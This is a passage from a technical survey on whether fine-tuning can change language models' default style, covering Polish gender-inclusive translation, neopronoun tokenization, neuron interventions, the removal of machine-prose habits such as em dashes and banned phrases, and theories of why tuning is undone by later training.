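The third-placed system did use tuning. In *Lightweight IPIS Instruction Tuning of Bielik-7B for Gender-Inclusive Polish↔English Translation*, Czajka (2025) trained a smaller Bielik on the 1,728 examples with a single graphics card. It scored about 21 on a version of BLEU, compared with about 69 for the leading system. Czajka capped translations at 256 tokens, which may have cut off longer passages. The entry is more useful for its description of the errors, which include reverting to the generic masculine, misplacing the asterisk and adding inclusive forms where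 none are needed.

These errors seem to have different causes. The new forms are rare in the pretraining text, they have to agree grammatically with other words, and the norm applies to only some of the people a text mentions.

### Rare forms and split words

The effect of rarity is easiest to isolate in English, with newer pronouns such as *xe* ("xe lost xir keys"). *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) found that rarity makes these pronouns harder for models to handle in two ways. The training data contains few examples of them, and the tokenizer splits them into smaller pieces.

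The pieces come from byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose a model's tokens. It starts with very small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Frequent words such as *her* end up as single tokens. Rare words stay split, so *xem* is *x* plus *em*, and *xirself* is *x*, *ir* and *self*. A piece like *em* also occurs in many unrelated words, which makes it harder for a model to learn that *xem* is a pronoun.

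Ovalle and colleagues tested whether Pythia, a family of small base models, uses people's stated pronouns. Each test item gives a person's pronouns, then leaves a gap in a sentence about that person. The model's answer is the pronoun to which it assigns the highest probability among those of the same grammatical form. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose correctly 97% of the time for people who use *he* and 0.7% of the time for people who use *xe*. A model 20 times as large did no better with *xe*, at 0.3%.

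They then trained the smallest model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced a tenth of the gendered pronouns with forms of *xe*. In some versions they gave each of these forms a token of its own. In some they trained all the weights, and in others only the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into the numbers the network works with. These are the percentages of correct choices:

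| What they trained | Tokens for *xe* forms | *he* | *she* | *xe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Split | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| All weights | Split | 89.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 |
| All weights | Whole | 94.8 | 83.5 | 37.8 |
| Embedding layer only | Split | 86.5 | 72.9 | 16.8 |
| Embedding layer only | Whole | 85.0 | 72.2 | 53.6 |

Representing each new pronoun as a single token more than doubled the gain from ordinary training on the same biographies. Training only the embedding layer worked even better, presumably because the model could learn to use the new words as pronouns without changing the grammar it learned in pretraining. Increasing the share of pronouns replaced from a tenth to half helped less, with a best result of 58.4%.

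Whole tokens also helped the model treat *xe* as a pronoun. In 85% of cases, the untuned model preferred an ungrammatical sentence with a word such as *the* or *those* before the *xe* form. The rate was 89% after ordinary training, but 27% after training with whole tokens.

Every test item states which pronouns to use, so this evidence shows what the models can do on request, not what they do by default. The models are very small by current standards, and they were fine-tuned on running text rather than instruction-tuned. A larger model trained on more examples may better handle words that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

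The same problem probably affects the asterisk forms in Polish. A tokenizer will almost certainly split *pianist\*ów/ek* into several pieces, and the model has to produce each one correctly, whereas the spelled-out *pianistów i pianistek* is just two ordinary nouns and a conjunction. Czajka found that the tuned Bielik sometimes wrote *pracowni\*cy/ce* instead of *pracownic\*y/e*. Both expand to the correct words for male and female employees, so only the new spelling was wrong.

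Wróblewska and Żuk expanded all the forms before scoring the proofreading, so their results can't show whether the spelled-out pairs are easier. If they are, a company could make its norm easier to teach by choosing forms made of common words.

### Making the other words agree

An inclusive noun requires changes to other words, sometimes several sentences later. Under the rules in the IPIS system prompt, a text that introduces a student as *student\*ka* must use *jego/jej* ("his/her") if it later mentions the student's absence. Numerals can change too, because Polish uses a special numeral for mixed groups, so five candidates of both sexes are *pięcioro kandydat\*ów/ek*.

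If a sentence needs three linked changes and the model has an independent 56% chance of making each one, it gets all three right about 18% of the time. But a model that changes the noun is probably more likely to change the verb as well. The published scores can't show whether it is, because they count words across the whole test set instead of complete phrases. They also ignore word order, so a model that pairs the feminine noun with the masculine verb and the masculine noun with the feminine verb gets a full score.

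A model can learn which pronoun to use and still get its grammatical form wrong. Ovalle and colleagues also tested whether their models chose the right form, such as *xe* rather than *xem* for the subject of a sentence. The model that was best at choosing *xe* still chose the wrong form in 60% of cases, compared with 79% before tuning. For *he*, the untuned model was wrong in only 8% of cases.

Tuning seems to work better on models that are already proficient in Polish. Before tuning, the Polish-focused models were no better at inclusive proofreading than the multilingual ones. After tuning, Bielik-7B scored 53.49, compared with 43.29 for Mistral-7B, which belongs to the family Bielik derives from. PLLuM-12B scored 58.62 to Mistral-Nemo's 52.66, and Llama-PLLuM-8B scored 53.04 to Llama-8B's 48.04.

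The extra Polish text made these models easier to tune, even though it was mostly standard Polish, full of generic masculines. This was probably because it also taught them the feminine forms and agreement rules that inclusive writing depends on. The strength of the habit was therefore not the main obstacle, and the amount of pretraining text that contains a usage is a poor guide to how hard that usage will be to override.

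### Judging when the norm applies

Some of the hardest cases depend on facts that the sentence doesn't contain. Wróblewska and Żuk discuss "Patients rated Medifem positively." Medifem is a women's clinic, so the translation should use only the feminine *pacjentki*. For an eye clinic, the translation should name both male and female patients. The English grammar is the same in both cases, so a translator has to know what kind of clinic it is. Similarly, "the Rector of AMU" needs a feminine noun because the rector of that university is a woman.

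Making inclusive forms more likely everywhere can't solve this problem, and better training examples help only if the model can infer who the people are.

Wróblewska and Żuk note that precision was higher than recall and conclude that the tuned models make changes mainly when they are confident. That fits most of the models, though Mistral-7B had a precision of 40% and a recall of 48%. But even the best model was not very cautious, since its precision of 64% means that more than a third of its changes didn't match the experts'. Some of those changes will be misspelled forms or acceptable alternatives, and the scores don't separate these from cases where the model applied the norm to the wrong people.

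Czajka gives an example of the tuned model using gender-inclusive forms too widely. It wrote *ochrony konsument\*ów/ek* ("protection of consumers", in both genders), where the adjective in *ochrony konsumenckiej* ("consumer protection") would have avoided specifying the consumers' gender. The model's phrase is correct Polish, but it makes the text more cumbersome for no benefit.

Training data can also directly teach a model to overuse gender-neutral wording. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, compiled 692 pairs of gendered English words and neutral replacements, such as *fireman* and *fire fighter*, and used them to rewrite a small set of web pages, news articles and encyclopedia articles. In one version of the data, a program also changed *he* and *she* to *they* throughout, so "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters". The replacements ignored context, except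 that they left words in proper names unchanged. A model that learned this style thoroughly would write *they* about someone the text has just identified as a man. The experts who prepared IPIS avoided this by keeping masculine forms for people like Emanuel Ax, but they had to read every passage to do so.

### Switching off neurons instead of tuning

Researchers can also change a model's gendered wording without training it. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for individual neurons tied to masculine, feminine or neutral English. Neurons are small units inside a model's layers that respond more or less strongly to a given text.

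They ran thousands of sentences of each kind through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. They assigned a neuron to a category if it responded clearly more to that category than to the other two, based on its average response, how often it was active and the relative size of the difference. Then they asked the models to rewrite sentences in a named category, and switched off the neurons assigned to the other two while the models wrote. The weights stayed the same, so removing the intervention restores the original model.

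The intervention changed word counts only slightly. When Llama rewrote sentences in the feminine, for example, feminine words rose by 0.89 percentage points as a share of all words on the larger of two test sets, and most other changes were smaller. The benefit was clearer to two human raters, who judged that 94% and 99% of the rewritten sentences had the requested gender, up from 87% and 85% without the intervention. One rater found that the rewrites kept the original meaning slightly more often with the intervention, but the other found that they kept it less often, 86% of the time instead of 93%.

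Neutral wording was the hardest to control. Switching off the masculine and feminine neurons slightly increased the use of neutral words in one of the four combinations of model and test set, and left it unchanged or slightly reduced it in the other three. This may be because neutral sentences have less in common with each other. *She* and *woman* are reliable signs of feminine text, but a word like *person* occurs in texts of all kinds.

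Most of the selected neurons were in the first few layers. Since each sentence in the larger dataset contained an explicitly gendered or neutral noun and a matching pronoun, these neurons may largely respond to particular words. If so, they are unlikely to help with the women's clinic example, where the model has to infer gender from knowledge of the world.

These experiments also measured a style that the models were asked to use, but the starting point was very different from the Polish one. The English models already produced the requested gender about 86% of the time, so the intervention only had to suppress some competing wording. Switching off neurons can't teach a model a form it has hardly ever seen, such as *pianist\*ów/ek*. A model needs examples of rare forms, either in training or in its prompt.

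### Does the new usage appear unasked?

Wróblewska and Żuk's scores measure how well their tuned models use gender-inclusive language when asked to, both in proofreading and in translation into Polish. The scores therefore don't show that the models write inclusively by default, although the paper describes inclusivity as an "inherent feature" of them.

There is reason to expect tuning to change the default at least somewhat. As with inoculation prompting, training changes a default little when the training requests already produce the desired style. But here the untuned models made at most 14% of the needed changes, even with detailed instructions.

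However, the tuning task is narrow, which suggests that the inclusive forms may not carry over to other kinds of writing. Correcting a passage that someone has supplied is unlike writing a letter or explaining a law, and the data fit the rule "add inclusive forms when correcting a text" as well as they fit "use inclusive forms". In experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, models trained on a single task mostly did not use its style for other tasks.

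The training loss covered the request as well as the answer, which may also matter, although this is an untested inference. In proofreading, the request includes the original passage, so roughly half of the scored Polish was standard text with generic masculines. The direct effect was probably small, because the models already gave those forms a high probability and had little left to learn. The models could also learn from the markers between turns that users write standard Polish and the assistant writes inclusive Polish. But the training did nothing to weaken the tendency to use generic masculines in the user's half, and it may have helped preserve it. Training a second copy with the request masked would show whether this matters.

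Bartl and Leavy used a kind of training better suited to changing a default. They continued training GPT-2, PHI-1.5 and RoBERTa, three small models from 2019 to 2023, on about 514,000 tokens of text rewritten with gender-neutral words. The data contained no requests, so nothing in it tied the neutral words to an instruction. But they measured gender stereotypes and hurtful language, not the models' choice of words.

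All three models improved on a test of how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, where the ideal score is 50%. RoBERTa's score, for example, fell from 60% to between 49% and 56%, depending on the version of the training. On another test of stereotypes, every trained version of PHI-1.5 did worse than the original. PHI-1.5 also completed sentences about men and women with hurtful words slightly more often after training, while GPT-2 did so less often. These tests don't measure how often the models wrote *chairman*.

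The models' default word choices would have been easy to count. A researcher could give the models the beginning of a news report about a committee's election and record which word they use for its new head. For the tuned Polish models, a researcher could request an article about a teachers' strike, without mentioning inclusive language, and count how often *nauczyciele* (the masculine plural) appears without *nauczycielki* (the feminine plural).

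## Can tuning remove the habits of machine prose?

Tuning can almost eliminate a single habit, such as the heavy use of em dashes. Removing the whole machine style is harder, and models released in September 2026 still use thousands of phrases much more often than people do. The most thorough change so far came from tuning models on one author's books, but researchers tested those models only on requests that named the author.

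The generic masculine is hard to override in Polish because writers use it constantly. Headings in short answers and words like *delve* are much rarer in human text, so it's less obvious where models get them. If they come from tuning, better tuning data might prevent them.

### Where do the habits come from?

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, base models often stayed closer to human style than tuned ones. The models received the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and continued them. The researchers then scored each continuation, and the real one, on six dimensions of register, such as how narrative a text is. For each dimension $d$, they took the average difference between model and human and scaled it by the ordinary variation within human texts. They combined the six results $b_d$ into one score, which is lowest for the most human-like model:

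$$B=\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+\dots+b_6^2}$$

The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 did best, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. The tuned version failed completely on some texts. Its continuations of these all had nearly the same register, however much the originals varied, as if the model had reverted to a default.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the tuned models. Base models continued the text, while tuned models tended to summarize it or answer questions in it, so they needed a system prompt asking for a continuation in the same style. That prompt may have affected their style. When GPT-3.5 received ChatGPT's long system prompt, its style was closer to GPT-4o's than to its own with the short prompt.

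These results agree with *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which also gave models a human text to continue. Both experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about how models write by default.

Mahapatra sampled free-standing answers and found no significant difference between base and tuned models, but with only four pairs the test was weak. Even the roughly thirteenfold rise in the OLMo pair had a p-value of 0.26, so a difference this large would occur about a quarter of the time if tuning had no effect. The Mistral pair also mixed versions, with 0.3 for the base model and 0.2 for the tuned one.

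Some habits can exist before tuning. In Mahapatra's data, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" at about 178 times the human rate. But a recent base model may not reflect only human habits, because its pretraining text can include the output of earlier tuned models.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) measured grammatical variety instead of distance from human text. The researchers gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. They used a parser to sort the grammatical constructions into types, then calculated the Shannon index, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of type $i$. The index is higher when there are more types and when their shares are more even.

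Tuned models from 2024 and 2025 used a narrower range of constructions than base models from 2023, while the newspaper's own writing hardly changed. The newer models favoured participial phrases such as "killing all on board". They also used fewer names, dates and measurements, which Gude and colleagues attribute to caution about stating false facts. If so, some of the variety was lost because the models avoided inventing details. The two groups of models also differed in age, size, training data and prompts, so the study can't show how much of the change came from tuning.

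### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can create a habit. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage this personality also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

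Answers written with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. But as creature words became more common in training with the Nerdy prompt, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks the habit then grew stronger because some answers that models wrote during reinforcement learning were reused as examples for later fine-tuning. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

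In March 2026 OpenAI retired the nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a standing instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction forbade mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI's post explains how the habit arose, but it gives no figures for a model trained after the fixes, so it is weaker evidence of how well retraining removes such a habit.

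### Does the source determine the remedy?

Mahapatra argues that fine-tuning can't fix the "AI voice" because alignment training didn't cause it. The conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. The Polish models learned the generic masculine in pretraining, and tuning still changed much of their usage.

Mahapatra's own remedy acts during pretraining. It adds a reward for uncertainty to the usual loss:

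$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-\lambda H$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the next-token loss, $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly it spreads probability over tokens), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. With $\lambda=5$, a 410-million-parameter model used the stylistic features at 0.78 times the human rate on average, compared with 0.63 times without the reward.

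That average is a poor guide, because overuse of one feature cancels underuse of another. The model with the average of 0.78 used "robust" 4.6 times as often as people do and never used parentheses. Its perplexity on human text rose from 48 to 787, and a model that predicts human text so badly is unlikely to write like a human in other respects.

### Tuning on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* provides much better evidence that tuning can remove the habits of machine prose. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write.

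For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on that author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to write the original passage from the description. The training data excluded the passages that the test excerpts were based on.

Readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style and, in a separate task, the better written one. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work, and another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training. In this table of odds ratios, a number above 1 means that readers favoured the model:

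| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Tuning reversed the trained readers' preference on both questions, but odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. The ratio of 8.16 corresponds to choosing the tuned model 74% of the time, and the ratio of 1.87 for quality corresponds to only 58%. At 74%, the odds of choosing the tuned model are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8 to 1, and the odds ratio squares that number because it divides by the odds of choosing the human, 0.26/0.74.

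A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), analyses the reasons readers gave. Trained readers wrote about narrative voice, imagery and syntax, while general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity. General readers didn't mark down text that software could identify as machine-written. If the people judging answers for preference tuning are like these general readers, their judgments will do little to discourage machine habits and may well encourage them.

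The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the tuned ones. Another, GPTZero, flagged 91% and 0%, respectively. Clichés were part of the difference, but before tuning, cliché density accounted for only 16.4% of the link between a text's detection score and the trained readers' dislike of it. After tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

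The tuned models wrote one excerpt for each author, so all the results for tuning come from 30 texts. The 3% that Pangram flagged is a single excerpt. The prompted excerpts also came from three models and covered more authors. Still, readers' preference for the machine's style rose with tuning for 29 of the 30 authors, and for its quality for 24, so the larger set of authors doesn't explain the reversal.

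Prompting is still a weak way to get this effect, at least with little sample text. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, six models available in January 2026 imitated reviewers after reading a sample of their writing. Most didn't come close enough to pass as the same author. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. The tuned GPT-4o models don't seem to have relied on copying, since the overlap between their excerpts and the authors' texts was between 0.16 and 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical wording.

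These experiments produced models that each imitate one author, not a general assistant with a new default style. Every training and test request asked for an excerpt "emulating the style and voice" of a named author. Nobody tested the tuned models on ordinary questions, such as why bread goes stale, so we don't know whether the headings and clichés would have returned.

### Why examples are a weak way to forbid a phrase

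Many rules for machine prose are bans, and ordinary instruction tuning teaches a ban only indirectly. Suppose a company wants its model to stop writing "her voice barely above a whisper", and tunes it on stories that don't contain the phrase. Where a story says "her voice shook", the model may have given "barely" a 30% chance of following "her voice", and training on "shook" lowers that chance.

If no training story contains "her voice barely above a", tuning never trains the model on what to write after those words. The model can learn to avoid the phrase only at its beginning, and only in contexts that resemble the training stories. If it still writes "barely above a" in some other context, tuning has not made it less likely to add "whisper".

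In preference tuning, the rejected answer can contain an unwanted phrase, but it usually differs from the preferred answer in hundreds of other tokens too, so the training signal is spread across all of them. A more precise method is to find the position where the model starts the phrase and train only on the choice of token there.

### Antislop and the choice of a single token

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built a method for removing the habits of machine prose. They first had a model write 2,000 stories and compared its words and phrases with those in human writing. Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do. They then put the most overused words and phrases on a ban list.

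They then had the model write more stories with a program that checks the output for banned phrases. When one appears, the program goes back to the token where it started, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. This works without training, but the backtracking cuts the model's generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on how many phrases are banned.

The program also records what happened for use as training data. Each example consists of the story up to the banned phrase, the token that would have started it, and several plausible alternatives. For instance, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

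Training tries to give each alternative a lead over the rejected token. Write $y_r$ for the logit of the rejected token, $y_c$ for the logit of an alternative $c$ in the set $C$, and $m$ for the desired lead. The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}w_c\,\log\left(1+e^{\,m-(y_c-y_r)}\right)}{\sum_{c\in C}w_c}$$

The weight $w_c$ shrinks as an alternative approaches the desired lead and is zero once it gets there, so training stops raising that alternative relative to the banned token. A lead of 2 in logits makes an alternative about 7.4 times as probable as the banned token. If "Elara" started with a logit 3 higher than "Nadia", which makes it about 20 times as probable, training has to change the difference between them by 5 to give "Nadia" that lead.

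The loss has two more terms that limit side effects. One penalizes the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives only when they move more than a certain distance. The other penalizes any change to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary.

Paech and colleagues compared this method with DPO, trained on the same token pairs. They tested both on 1,000 new story requests. The requests didn't mention the banned phrases, so this is a direct measure of a default, though only for fiction. GPT-5 graded the quality of the writing out of 100, and the researchers scaled the variety of the vocabulary so that the original model scored 100:

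| Training of Gemma-3-12B | Phrases on the list | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| Antislop | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| Antislop | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| Antislop | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Antislop removed 83% to 92% of the banned phrases, and writing quality never fell by more than 1%. DPO removed 81% to 82% but reduced quality much more. Paech and colleagues report a loss of 6 to 15 points, although the loss calculated from the scores in the table is about 5 to 13.

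The comparison probably exaggerates Antislop's advantage. Both methods trained the model until it preferred the alternative in 85% of the pairs, but DPO had started to damage the writing at about 40%. With a stronger constraint, DPO did less damage but also removed fewer phrases. The researchers also didn't compare Antislop with plain instruction tuning. This would have been easy, because the backtracking program writes stories without the banned phrases, and they could have trained a second model on those.

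Antislop's safeguards strongly affect both how many banned phrases it removes and the quality of the model's output. In a separate experiment, the default settings removed 85% of the phrases and left the quality score at 68. They lowered the rejected tokens' logits by 3.9 on average and raised the alternatives' by 1.2. Without the rule that stops training once an alternative has a sufficient lead, training removed 98% of the phrases, but quality fell to 20. With a much stronger penalty on changing the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives, quality was 70, but training removed only 56% of the phrases.

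The method also worked on Mistral-Small, removing 89% of the phrases on a shorter list. Llama-3.3-70B tended to become repetitive, so the researchers trained only its output layer and removed 66%. This suggests that a shallow change can remove a large share of banned phrases, as the earlier arithmetic about logits implied.

Longer patterns are harder to remove this way. Paech and colleagues used the backtracking program to eliminate "It's not X, it's Y" from a small Qwen model's output, but they didn't report training that ban into the weights. The pattern starts with ordinary words, so lowering the score of its first token could easily discourage many acceptable sentences.

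The measured reduction also covers only phrases on the list. The alternatives come from the model's own predictions, so a model that stops naming its heroines Elara may start naming too many of them Nadia. The variety scores make a drastic loss of variety unlikely, but they wouldn't reveal a few newly overused names or phrases. To find those, researchers would have to compare the tuned model's stories with human writing again and make a new list.

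### The em dash

The em dash is a simpler case because it is a single character that a program can count. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 tuned models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Four of them wrote the essays under three conditions: with no instruction about style, with a ban on markdown, and with a ban on both markdown and em dashes. These are the numbers of em dashes per 1,000 words:

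| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row measures default style and the other two measure style on request, which can differ greatly from the default. Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly as many dashes as DeepSeek V3 by default but used none when asked not to. GPT-4.1 still used almost four per essay when told to use none. If dashes occurred independently at that rate, about 2% of its 1,000-word essays would contain none.

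Among the other models, two tuned Llama models used no dashes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 3.53 per 1,000 words. Training on web text therefore does not inevitably lead to heavy use. Heavy use can also fall within the human range. Freeburg counted dashes in eight published essays and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. Eight of the 12 models exceeded that average, but none exceeded the highest essay. Most of these models had rates far above the roughly 0.4 per 1,000 words in Mahapatra's much larger mixture of human documents. But the models in Mahapatra's own sample averaged only 18% of that human rate, so the kind of text a model is writing must also matter.

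Freeburg suggests that the em dash is a remnant of markdown. In this account, models learn to mark boundaries in a text from web pages full of headings and lists, and they keep using the dash when markdown is banned because it is also normal punctuation. The results fit this only partly. A ban on markdown that didn't mention dashes reduced them by about 80% or more in five of the ten models that used them.

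The comparison of base and tuned models doesn't show that pretraining makes models overuse dashes. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version wrote none in about 9,200. Four dashes is a tiny sample, and the base model's rate is well below the average for the human essays.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in November 2025 that the company had tuned GPT-5.1 to suppress em dashes when users ask it to (Brewster, 2026). Default use fell too. GPT-5.4 used about a tenth as many dashes as GPT-4.1 when the request didn't mention style.

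### One habit gone, thousands left

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published by the marketing agency Graphite, is the largest recent survey of the habits of machine prose. It compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. All the models received one fixed prompt, which didn't ask them to imitate people or avoid known habits, so the survey measures the models' default style for web articles.

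By this measure, the em dash is disappearing as a sign of machine writing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used it 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes an update to the survey, in which the rate fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Claude Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5. That is about one dash in 67,000 words, far fewer than human writers use.

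A drop of this size takes only a moderate change in the model's predictions. Lowering the dash's logit by about 5.3 at every position would make it roughly 195 times less likely, which matches the drop between the two Claude models. This change is about as large as the one Antislop made for its banned phrases. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company did anything like this, and Druck is only guessing that the laboratories test for well-known habits and train against them. The figures therefore show that developers can change this default, but not whether instruction tuning was enough.

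Other patterns are much more persistent. Graphite counts a word, phrase or sentence pattern as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as people do and it's common enough to measure reliably. Across the nine models, Druck found nearly 13,000 tells besides the em dash. Opus 5 used "less like a ... and more like" about 105 times as often as human writers.

The number of machine-prose tells has fallen in successive Claude models, from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, tells fell by only 4%, while dashes fell by 99%. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

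The totals are hard to interpret on their own, because any two large collections of text will differ in some phrases, even if people wrote both. Many tells probably overlap too, since a long phrase contains shorter ones. The specific habits that changed are more informative. Sol and Astra shared only 45% of the tells that Druck found in them. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Opus 5.5 largely stopped using "is genuinely", which was common in Opus 5, but used "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5 did.

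Astra used a set of familiar signs of machine prose, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than people do, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. Judged by the familiar words alone, its writing would look more restrained than human prose. A developer could produce this pattern by targeting only well-known habits.

Graphite's measure compares how often a model and people use each word, so it doesn't rely on a fixed list of words. A score of zero means the frequencies match. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, down from 0.064 for Opus 5, while Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for Sol. By this measure, Claude's default style moved closer to human writing and GPT's moved slightly further away, though both now use very few dashes.

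Opus 5.5 also scored 37% lower than Opus 5 for "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for writing that uses metaphor and flourish instead of direct statement. Its score of 10.6 was still above the human score of 6.7. However, Claude Opus 5 did the scoring, and a model may not detect flourishes that it uses itself.

Human writing is changing as well. Brewster found that the average top essay on Substack, a newsletter platform, had about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly five in early 2026. Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English web pages and found that words and punctuation typical of AI text have become more common. Some of that text probably came from models, and some from people who have picked up the habits. Researchers who want a human baseline therefore need text from before late 2022. Developers who pretrain on newer text may get a base model that has machine habits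 before any tuning.

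## How long does a new default last?

A tuned model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so a new default doesn't wear off with use. Further training can undo it, sometimes with far fewer examples than the original tuning used. A style that comes only from a system prompt tends to fade during a long conversation.

There are two theories about why later training undoes tuning so easily. The experiments behind them deal with safety and the sentiment of film reviews. Neither study tests a style norm such as inclusive wording, so applying the theories to house style is an inference.

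### Training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because a standard coding scheme needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with probability $p$. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total for a whole text is the training loss in different units, so a lower loss means better compression.

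A model of limited size can't compress every dataset equally well, and the total compressed size is lowest when it prioritises the largest one. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that invests in its one big city before its villages.

Their theorem involves three datasets. $D_1$ is the pretraining text, $D_2$ is the much smaller tuning set, and $D_3$ is a small amount of later training data. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two. As $D_3$ grows, these measures change at related rates:

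$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are roughly proportional. If the pretraining text is a million times as large as the tuning set, a small amount of later training changes the model's fit to the tuning set on the order of a million times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

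Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them puts the same force on both, so a spring ten times as stiff stretches a tenth as far. Stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and stretch represents the change in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. They call a tuned model elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back close to its original behaviour with much less data than the tuning used.

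### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats the model as compressing all three datasets at once, but real training happens in stages. During tuning, each step reduces the loss on the tuning examples alone, so the pretraining text no longer has any direct influence.

This matters because the norm would be very rare in such a mixture. If one text in a million followed it, about one answer in a million would too, unless something in the context, such as the markers around each turn, distinguished the two kinds of text. Tuning in stages can get a model to follow the norm in 99% of its answers, so the theorem's assumption about the starting state doesn't hold for a tuned model.

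The theorem also assumes that the three datasets are statistically independent and have the same heavy-tailed distribution, so it doesn't account for what the later data contain. A hundred answers full of headings should weaken a plain-prose norm more than a hundred plain answers would, but the theorem gives the same result for both.

The direction of the effect is unclear. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher value should mean a better fit, but they interpret an increase as a worse fit. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the extra data improves the fit to both datasets. It gives some reason to expect a larger effect on small datasets than on large ones, but evidence for a return to pretraining behaviour has to come from experiments.

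### Resistance and rebound

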